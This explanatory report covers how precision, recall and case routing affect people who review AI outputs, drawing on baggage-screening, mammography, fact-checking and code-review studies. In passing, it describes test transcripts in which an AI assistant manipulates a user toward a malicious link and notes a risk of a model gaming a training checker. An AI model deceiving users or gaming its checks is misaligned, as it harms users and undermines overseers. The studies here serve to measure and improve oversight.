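People can also get worse at searching when targets are rare. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier visual search experiments that link low prevalence to poorer detection. Someone who almost never finds a target has good reason to expect nothing in the next image, and may stop looking sooner.

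A high-recall model misses few positives. In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose a lower threshold raised recall from 90% to 95% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. Five positives would then remain among 8,915 unflagged cases, or about one in 1,800 instead of one in 940. In their 2022 paper, Huegli and colleagues note that people are more likely to overlook a system's misses when it seldom makes any. S may therefore fall as recall rises, even if reviewers are as diligent as before. The loss is limited because few misses remain, but reviewers may not catch those few.

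A developer who measures S on a test set where half the cases are positive will probably overestimate it. A better test mixes known positives into ordinary work at close to their natural rate, as airports do with projected images. This takes much longer because positives are rare.

### Flags that draw attention away

A false alarm can also cause a miss elsewhere in the same case. The 2025 experiment tested this with 99 screeners, who looked for bombs, guns and knives while the software flagged only possible explosives. Each screener saw 48 correct flags and 32 false ones. The false flags appeared on harmless bags for one group, on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for another, and on a mixture of the two for a third.

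Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when false flags pointed to the wrong place in the same bag. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise. The flags did not impair the search for bombs, and all groups found 90–93% of them, compared with 75% for the software alone. These bombs had recognisable parts that screeners train to spot, unlike the concealed ones in the 2022 experiment. Good reviewers can therefore add a lot to a noisy detector when they are able to judge what it flags.

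Distraction of this kind may help explain the disappointing record of older computer-aided detection in mammography, which marked suspicious spots for radiologists. Lehman and colleagues compared screening with and without it in 2015. According to Inkpen and colleagues' summary of the study, recall was lower with the software, while the true negative rate and overall performance did not change. Radiologists' dismissal of marks cannot alone explain the lower recall, because a radiologist who ignored every mark but searched as usual would do as well as one without the software. Radiologists may have searched unmarked areas less carefully, or misplaced marks may have distracted them. In earlier studies of breast screening, cited in the 2025 baggage paper, misplaced marks reduced the benefit radiologists got from such software. However, Lehman and colleagues report an association, so differences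 between the patients or clinics compared could also have contributed. Because the software was of an older generation, the result is also little evidence of how accurate current models are.

Even obviously wrong flags may be harmful. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, 120 participants searched greyscale X-rays of baggage with software that made either plausible false flags, on objects resembling a prohibited item, or implausible ones. With the implausible flags, participants performed worse and followed the software's suggestions more often. In the face-recognition result, by contrast, people were more likely to accept false matches when the faces looked alike. Perhaps people trust their own eyes with faces but assume that software can detect things in an X-ray that they can't. A low threshold tends to add implausible flags, so developers should test how reviewers treat them rather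 than assume they are easy to reject.

### Tolerance is a poor guide to performance

People often say they would rather have false alarms than misses. Users of the meeting assistant that Kocielnik and colleagues tested in 2019 preferred the high-recall version. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) found a similar preference. Participants saw image sequences in which a simulated AI had highlighted people near railway tracks, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. In the second of three experiments, each with 33 participants, the average rating was 95 when the AI made no mistakes, 79 when it highlighted an object such as a safety vest, and 65 when it missed a person.

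The ratings depended strongly on danger. A missed person on the tracks just in front of the train brought the rating down to 38, while one far away and off the tracks left it at 80. For mistakes off the tracks, participants rated misses below false alarms only when the mistake was close to the train. They judged the AI this way even though Müller had told them it could detect people but not assess risk. In the third experiment, adding false alarms to sequences that already contained misses lowered the average rating only from 72 to 65.

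These ratings show which mistakes people consider serious, but not which ones impair their work, because participants judged a finished set of highlights and did not have to find anyone themselves. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, false alarms hurt performance more than misses did.

The baggage experiments found little connection between screeners' attitudes to the software and their behaviour. Among 59 screeners in the 2022 experiment, ratings of trust in the software did not correlate significantly with how often they acted on a flag or relied on the absence of one. In the 2025 experiment, all three groups rated their trust in the software at about 3 out of 7, although some groups missed more knives because of the software. Tolerance still matters to developers, because reviewers may switch off a tool that annoys them. But a survey can't replace counting the flags that reviewers wrongly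 dismiss and the positives they overlook.

### Graded flags and confidence scores

One possible remedy is to tell reviewers how certain each flag is, so that false alarms among the less certain flags do not make them distrust the more certain ones. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a two-message system ("danger" and "safe") with a four-message system that added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. Eighteen students searched simulated subway baggage, six at each of three levels of software accuracy.

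| Software accuracy | d′ of software alone | d′ with plain messages | Precision of plain "danger" | Precision of graded "danger" and "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | 50% | 69% and 41% |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | 63% | 77% and 44% |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 79% | 89% and 43% |

Graded messages made no significant difference at 70% or 80% accuracy. At 90%, students did significantly worse with them, scoring 1.87, which was lower than the software alone. This is odd, because students could have treated "danger" and "warning" alike and done as well as with plain messages. Perhaps the uncertain grades led students to second-guess software that was usually right. The group had only six people, so the result could also be due to chance. Zhou excluded a participant for being less accurate than the software, which makes the results for people and software together look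 better than they were.

Confidence scores have done better in an experiment with more people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people recruited online to judge which colour was most common among moving dots, and gave them advice and a confidence score from a simulated AI. Among equally accurate AIs, people made better decisions with one that was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help people decide which answers to reject.

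Li and Steyvers measure how informative an AI's confidence scores are as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means the scores are useless. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and follows the AI only when it is more likely to be right than they are. By Li and Steyvers' formula, the pair would be right 76% of the time with an AI that is 75% accurate and has a value of 0.6, but 83% of the time with an AI that is only 70% accurate and has a value of 0.9. These are upper estimates, because they assume the person knows their own accuracy and interprets the scores perfectly. The experiment confirmed that a less accurate AI with more informative scores can lead to better decisions. High scores may also make reviewers put in less effort, which would matter most when the model is confidently wrong.

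### Information, practice and fixed rules

Telling reviewers the error rates and letting them practise did not solve the problem in the baggage experiments. In 2022 the researchers told screeners the software's recall and false alarm rate and gave them 56 practice images with feedback, but the screeners still dismissed 42–54% of correct flags. There was no comparison group without the information and practice, so we can't tell whether these measures helped a little or not at all. Few of the blood-vessel volunteers learned from feedback which type of error their assistant made more often.

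When fewer than half of the flags are right, CASRA recommends instructing screeners to send every flagged bag for a further search, or having the system do so automatically. In the 2022 experiment, this rule would have caught at least the 75% of bombs that the software flagged, instead of the roughly 54% or 39% that screeners caught. Staff would also have searched about 9% of the harmless bags, more than screeners sent on by their own judgement.

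A rule like this changes the best threshold. The first screener no longer filters out false alarms, so the developer should set the threshold as if the model were acting alone, counting each needless search as the loss from a false alarm. Earlier computer simulations cited by CASRA suggest that airports could search 5% of bags without extra staff but that 20% would be impractical, which favours the high-precision detector. With a fixed rule, that detector would catch at least 60% of bare explosives. If screeners were free to dismiss flags from the high-recall detector, about 50% would be caught, even if screeners found half of the explosives it missed. Screeners would still have to inspect unflagged bags, because the software misses some bombs and does not detect guns or knives.

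## Sending only some cases to people

When a rule sends every flagged bag for a search, the first screener no longer decides what to do with flagged bags. Routing extends this idea by assigning each case to the model, a person or both. A common form uses two cut-offs instead of a single threshold. The model treats cases that score below the lower cut-off as negative and acts on those above the upper one, and people judge the rest.

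The costs used earlier to set a single threshold also give the two cut-offs. V is still the value of catching a positive, L the loss from acting on a false alarm and c the cost of a person's check. Let h now be the chance that a person recognises a positive that the model sends them, and f the chance that they wrongly mark a negative. For a case with probability p of being positive, the average losses are

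leave it: pV

act on it automatically: (1 − p)L

ask a person: p(1 − h)V + (1 − p)fL + c

Asking a person loses least when p lies between

lower cut-off = (c + fL) / (hV + fL)

upper cut-off = ((1 − f)L − c) / ((1 − h)V + (1 − f)L)

The lower cut-off comes from the earlier formula with u set to zero, because nobody looks at the cases the model dismisses. The table again uses 100 minutes for V, 20 for L and 2 for c.

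| Positives the reviewer recognises (h) | Negatives wrongly marked (f) | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The best of these reviewers should judge every case with a 3% to 71% chance of being positive. Above 71%, a review loses more time than it saves, because each check takes two minutes and the reviewer would dismiss one positive in 20, losing 100 minutes each time. Weaker reviewers should see fewer cases, with both cut-offs closer to 16.7%, the threshold for a model acting alone. If the cut-offs cross, the model should decide every case itself.

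When a wrong action would be too serious to risk automating, as with an arrest, people have to approve every positive, so only the lower cut-off remains. Reviewers then see every case the AI flags and no others.

Routing also changes the mix of cases that people see. Removing the near-certain negatives leaves a higher share of positives, which may help because people can search poorly when positives are rare. But nobody will find the positives that score below the lower cut-off.

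### A thousand cases

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and both kinds of error matter equally. It is confident on 800 cases and gets 95% of them right. It is unsure on the other 200 and gets 60% of them right.

| Who judges the 200 | Right among the 800 | Right among the 200 | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 760 | 120 | 88.0% |
| People who are right on 75% of them | 760 | 150 | 91.0% |
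| People who are right on 58% of them | 760 | 116 | 87.6% |

The change in accuracy equals the share of cases sent to people multiplied by the difference between people's accuracy and the model's on those cases. In the second row, that is 0.2 × 15, or three percentage points.

People's accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter. Reviewers who would get 80% of the 800 and 75% of the 200 right have an overall accuracy of 79%, nine points below the model's, but sending them the 200 improves the result. It makes the result worse if the reviewers would get 96% of the 800 and 58% of the 200 right, even though their overall accuracy (88.4%) is slightly higher than the model's. A developer therefore needs to test people on a fair number of the cases the model is unsure about. With 200 test cases, a true accuracy of 60% could easily be measured as anything from 53% to 67%, which is too imprecise to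 distinguish the reviewers in the last row from the model.

Even perfect reviewers would raise the total only to 96%, because 40 of the model's errors are in high-confidence cases, which nobody checks.

### Rating the accuracy of AI answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a real task in which people did better than the AI on the cases it was uncertain about. They compared ways of checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. They built an AI rater that split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. They also recruited 475 people online to rate the same 1,918 sentences without the AI's help.

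Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on average. The majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, well below the model's 87.7%. The researchers then used the human majority only for the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
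| Model | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority | 71.3% | 82% | 80.6% |
| Combination | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |

The middle column follows from the other two. The combination was significantly more accurate than the model alone, partly because the model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so the 280 sentences included many of its errors. People also found those sentences only somewhat harder than the rest. The model's accuracy was about 32 percentage points lower on the uncertain sentences than on the confident ones, while people's was about 11 points lower.

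The gain of 1.6 points is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences they measured the gain on. However, a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the model. The gain also required several ratings per sentence. In a later round, single unaided raters averaged 69.3% on the 280 sentences, which would have produced a gain of about 1.3 points.

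That later round tested nine kinds of help for people judging low-confidence sentences. Only one significantly improved their accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed them the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the verdict was right (84–86% accuracy) but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The model is wrong on about 40% of the sentences sent to people, so its verdict is least useful on those cases. Help that works well across all cases may therefore be a poor choice once routing has removed the easy ones.

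With the evidence shown and several raters per sentence, people reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences and the combination reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a final round, unaided individual raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority verdicts with the model's gave 90.3%. By then, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The best way to divide cases and the best form of help can both change as reviewers gain experience.

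### When confidence picks the wrong cases

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), including Jain, tried the same approach on a much wider range of questions and gained almost nothing. The tasks covered reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, factual questions that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. About 420 people recruited online answered without seeing its answers, though they could search the web or consult other AI tools.

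The researchers avoided one weakness of the earlier study by setting the cut-offs on 40% of the questions and measuring the result on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority vote of three people was right on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, which is four more correct answers than the model alone. Three of the four were on factual questions that need a web search, which resemble the DeepMind task. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

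The gain was small partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Perfect routing, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would have reached about 78% accuracy. Actual routing achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

The 122 test questions on which the model was least confident show why the gap is so large. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

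| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 24 | 19 |
| People wrong | 22 | 57 |

The model alone got 46 questions right (37.7%). Perfect routing would have used the people's answers for the 19 questions that only they got right and the model's for the 22 that only it got right, giving 65 right answers (53.3%). The best rule based on confidence thresholds got 51 right (41.8%).

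All 122 questions had low confidence, so low confidence alone could not separate the 19 that only people got right from the 22 that only the model got right. Low confidence shows that the model may well be wrong, but not whether a person would do better. On 57 questions, both were wrong. The rule that reached 41.8% also used how confident the people were, which helped a little. This limitation mattered less in the DeepMind study, because people were clearly better than the model on the low-confidence sentences as a group. Here people were slightly worse, at 35.2% against the model's 37.7%.

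On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence did not even show where it was likely to be wrong. All 39 ways of calculating confidence scored close to 0.5 on the measure that Li and Steyvers used, where 0.5 means that the confidence scores are useless. Recalibration can't fix this, because no adjustment can separate right and wrong answers that have the same scores.

Yet people and the model had complementary strengths on these transcripts. In one set, the cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only the model caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. On the factual questions, people corrected the model on 12 that a single search could answer, but the model did better on those that required several linked facts. Routing cases by type might therefore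 work where routing by confidence fails. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues noticed these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, so a developer would need to confirm them on new cases before relying on them.

They also tried to make people better at the low-confidence questions. Showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. But most of the improvement came on questions the model had already answered correctly, and when the model was wrong, 61% of participants adopted its suggestion. This kind of help makes people more accurate but not much more useful alongside the model, because their correct answers add nothing when the model is already right. For majority answers, the accuracy possible with perfect routing stayed about the same (53.3% without help and 51.6% with it).

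In another version, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and sent people only those it was unsure of. On 20 low-confidence factual questions, this gave 11 right answers, compared with nine for unaided people and six for the model. It gave no right answers on 17 deception transcripts. In one transcript, an assistant tried to get the user to click a malicious link, but the model divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, its apparent topic. As a result, neither the model nor the participants were asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Before sending people parts of a case, a developer should check that the parts still cover the original question.

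### The fact-checking experiment

In both of these studies, the researchers tested cut-offs on data about unaided people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) develops a way to calculate the best division of cases from how people respond to a model's stated probability. The method measures how often people are right when they see each probability, then compares this with how often the model would be right on its own. A calibrated model is right 90% of the time on statements to which it gives a 90% or a 10% chance of being true, but only half the time on those to which it gives a 50% chance.

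Their experiment used statements based on Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing a calibrated probability that the statement was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the model's 73.3%. People did better than the model when it was least certain, judging 62% of statements correctly when it gave a probability of 50%. They did worse than the model when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so these are the cut-offs for leaving a statement to the model.

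People did worse on the confident cases because they gave the model's probability too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the model. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated how participants combined their own judgement with the model's probability, then simulated correcting each bias. Correcting the overconfidence raised simulated accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the underuse of the model's probability raised it by 0.1. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people form judgements. They also may not apply to professionals, since an earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern.

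Participants also made less effort when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement shown with a probability of 100% than on one shown with 50%. This is sensible if the model is nearly always right, and it reduced the quality of people's own information only slightly. But people add little by judging these cases if they neither investigate them closely nor follow the model.

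The first-stage results suggested that showing people a precise probability would not make them careless enough to lower their accuracy. People would judge about 73% of statements correctly when shown a probability of 24%, and about 79% when shown 81%, for an average of 76%. If the system showed the average probability of about 53% for both kinds of statement, accuracy would be only about 63%. Because showing the average lowered accuracy, the method selected a policy in which the model decides cases with extreme probabilities and people judge the rest with the model's exact probability on screen.

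In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tested that policy and four others.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the model | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People judge everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Model decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
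| Model decides the extremes, people judge the rest without the probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Model decides the extremes, people judge the rest with the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those nobody had to read. Both policies that divided the cases were more accurate than the model alone and took less than half as much human time as full review. The selected policy had the highest accuracy, but its advantage over hiding the probability was 0.2 percentage points and not statistically significant. In the middle range the model is close to guessing, so its probability is little help to reviewers. An organisation could hide the probability with almost no loss of accuracy, although the cut-offs would shift slightly, to about 0.40 and 0.67.

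The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system chooses what to show them. It predicted that people working without the model would be 67.3% accurate, and they reached 68.9%. The gap is probably because statements on which the model is confident are also somewhat easier for people. The accuracy figures also count calling a true statement false and calling a false statement true as equally bad, which would not suit cancer screening.

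The first stage describes people, not the model, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what a better model would change without rerunning the experiment. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People judge everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
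| Model decides the extremes, people judge the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, having people review everything would lower accuracy by more than three points. Sending them about one statement in seven would still raise accuracy, but hardly enough to justify paying them. That gain is also uncertain. When the researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the reference labels, 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous, so the model is probably more accurate than the table shows. The estimates also assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities just as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

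### Extra readers for high scores

Routing can also determine how many people review each case, without letting the model decide any case alone. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 98% of the women screened do not have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could identify which mammograms need a second reader.

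The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on the images for examinations scoring 8 or more. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

Here the extra reader reviews the examinations with the highest scores, rather than those in the middle, because even the highest scores leave uncertainty. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a 2023 study of past examinations, found that 92.7% of the cancers detected at screening had the highest score, 10, but so did 9.1% of the examinations judged negative. If screening can detect six cancers per 1,000 women, about one in 17 examinations with a score of 10 would contain one, compared with about one in 2,000 of the others.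 A second reader is therefore far more likely to find cancer among the examinations that score 10, but automatically calling all those women back for further examination would cause many false alarms.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the trial went to a single reader. The rest were read twice, so every 100 examinations needed about 110 readings instead of 200. This accounts for the 44% reduction in reading workload that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

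The main question was whether more cancers would go undetected with the lighter workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed about 106,000 women whom the trial had randomly assigned to the two groups, and counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

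| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| True negative rate (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, so the trial met its goal. It showed that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

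The higher recall was statistically significant, but the calculation counts every cancer detected at screening as a success. In this trial, recall is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that AI-supported screening detected about 338 cancers and standard screening about 262, a difference of 76, or 29%. However, there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening. Some of the other extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have come to light after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. It is still encouraging that the extra detections did not come with more false alarms, and that the AI-supported group had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers.

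For a screening programme that now uses two readers, this is strong evidence, because the trial compared the new arrangement directly with the existing one in ordinary practice. The older computer-aided detection software never had such a result. But MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show complementarity. The radiologists may have corrected many of the system's errors, or the system alone might have done as well as the two together.

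Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include that comparison. In 2023 its researchers reported that AI alone was on par with two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist with AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women. An AI-only group in MASAI could therefore have performed about as well as the groups with radiologists.

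MASAI also can't separate the effects of its parts. The AI routed the mammograms, showed readers its scores and marked the images for the same group of women, so the additional cancers could be due to any of these. A low score might have made a single reader less careful, while the marks on high-scoring images more than made up for it. The trial also didn't test any other cut-off score for adding a second reader. Lowering it from 10 to 9 would have meant more double readings and might have caught some of the 82 interval cancers, but the trial gives no estimate of how many.

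## Tuning assistants that write critiques

Most of the systems described so far give each case a score, and the developer sets a threshold on it. A language model that reviews a program or a research paper writes a list of problems instead. Precision is the share of its comments that are right, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. There is usually no score to set a threshold on, but developers can adjust the balance by changing the model's instructions, limiting the number of comments, generating several critiques and picking one, or using more computation to check comments before anyone sees them.

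Precision and recall are also harder to measure for critiques. In one example from OpenAI, a program was supposed to open only files in a permitted folder. It checked whether a file's path began with the folder's name, so it also allowed files from any other folder whose name started the same way. An AI critic flagged this security flaw, but it also criticized the program for being unable to write to files, a feature nobody had requested. Whoever measures precision has to decide whether such a nitpick counts as correct. Measuring recall requires a list of all the real problems, which rarely exists for ordinary code.

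### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

The critic in that example was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it to help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). If raters overlook a bug, training rewards ChatGPT for faulty code.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They were asked to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT was trained further to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

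With training alone, CriticGPT's comments were right more often than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on bugs that people had found in ordinary answers. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure that produces longer critiques and lets the developer choose their length.

### The search procedure

Every CriticGPT comment begins by quoting, or highlighting, a passage of the code. The procedure forces the model to start a highlight and generates four versions of what follows. The reward model scores them, and the best two go forward. The procedure then forces a new highlight in each of these and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of

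reward + bonus × number of highlighted passages

The invented example below shows how the bonus changes the choice. The highest total in each column is in bold.

| Critique | Reward | Total with bonus 0 | Total with bonus 0.2 | Total with bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 highlights | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 highlights | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
| 5 highlights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | **2.8** |

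The bonus is the largest loss of reward that the developer will accept for one more highlight. Going from two highlights to four lowers the reward by 0.15 per added highlight, so a bonus of 0.2 justifies it. Going from four to five lowers the reward by 0.4, so it needs a larger bonus. Raising the bonus requires no retraining and works like lowering a threshold, because it lets in comments that the reward model scores lower and that are more likely to be false or trivial.

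The bonus is measured in the reward model's units, so a developer can't calculate it from how much harm misses and false alarms do. In practice, developers can try several values and count the errors. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights, and used the one that averaged four in most of their experiments. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more false problems. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant collecting data and training a model separately for each value, which was too expensive.

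The search can only choose among critiques that the model can write. It also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no value of the bonus gave them high precision.

### What contractors did with the critiques

The contractors who reviewed Python code had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Some started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. They were therefore mainly filtering out false alarms, and only sometimes looking for problems the model had missed.

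| | Comprehensiveness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

Together, a contractor and the model were about as comprehensive as the model alone and invented fewer problems. The pair was complementary in this narrower sense, though it did not beat both of its members on either measure. OpenAI could also have reduced invented problems by lowering the bonus, without paying anyone to read the critiques. But for a given rate of invented problems and nitpicks, the pair was more comprehensive than the model was at any setting tested, so the contractors improved the critiques in a way that adjusting the bonus could not.

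It is less clear that the improvement justified their time. When raters compared critiques with those of unaided people for overall quality, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time and those of people working with CriticGPT 60% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so these ratings are no evidence that people working with CriticGPT wrote better critiques overall than the model alone.

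CriticGPT also helped people notice problems they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. Part of the gap may be due to CriticGPT picking out the more doubtful answers.

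In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and critiques did not significantly help them. The critic, an early version without the search procedure, mostly could not find the bugs. A larger bonus would probably have produced more comments on such code without identifying the bugs.

### OpenAI's reviewer for working programmers

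CriticGPT handled short pieces of code and was not suitable for everyday use. By December 2025, OpenAI was running a newer reviewer on every proposed change to its own code, and on more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Programmers call such a proposed change a pull request. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision. They want comments with a high value of

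P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is then worth showing when its probability of being correct is above

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

This is the earlier threshold rule for a reviewed model, with the effects of the reviewer's response included in the losses. Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. If catching the bug now saves an hour, the comment should be at least 23% likely to be right. If it saves 12 minutes, the comment should be at least 88% likely to be right. If it saves less than 10 minutes, the comment is not worth showing even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a note in someone's personal research code.

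Developers tune an AI code reviewer with written instructions, which can range from reporting only serious problems the model is sure about to reporting everything it can find. Each team can add its own rules in a file stored with its code. Anthropic's sample instructions for its review tool limit minor comments to five per review and list kinds of files to skip. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more often, so developers should measure precision again after rewriting them.

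Giving an AI reviewer more information can improve both precision and recall. Many earlier tools saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, although they give no figures in the text. One likely reason is that a changed line can look wrong, or harmless, until the reviewer sees how the rest of the program uses it. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

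They also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs on a test list even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. The test list contained only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the experiment can't show whether more computation also helps the reviewer find new ones.

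### Why programmers and annotators need different settings

The face-annotation experiment favoured high recall, but both choices depend on how much work a wrong recommendation creates for the reviewer. An annotator can reject a wrong box in two clicks, whereas a programmer who doubts a comment may have to read several files to check it.

Programmers can also ignore the tool, while an annotator has to deal with every box before the video is finished. Suppose one AI reviewer finds 60% of bugs but raises so many false alarms that programmers read only half of its comments. It leads them to 30% of the bugs. A more selective reviewer that finds 40% of bugs, and has 90% of its comments read, leads them to 36%. Trębacz and colleagues say they favored precision mainly because people bypass slow or noisy tools. But they call their balance of precision and recall an opinionated guess, and they report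 no experiment on how precision affects the share of comments that programmers read.

The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped rewarding people for reporting bugs after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026).

When a checker grades a model's code during training, no person reads its comments, so false alarms don't annoy anyone, but each missed bug may teach the model to repeat the mistake. The checker can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept an oversensitive checker in training but not in the product. They warn that one system used for both jobs could fail at both, for example if a model learns to satisfy the checker by writing overly cautious code.

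In *Deep Code Review*, a guide published by the software company Augment Code, Galstian (2026) argues that in everyday work a false alarm matters less if an AI agent reads the comments before a person does. Galstian therefore recommends that the first search aim for recall. This is plausible as long as the agent can recognise false alarms, because acting on one may damage correct code.

### What accepted comments do not measure

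Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. The share was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. These figures are a rough guide to precision, but they can be too low if busy authors ignore correct comments, or too high if authors make unnecessary changes to satisfy the tool. They provide almost no information about recall, because they don't include problems the reviewer missed.

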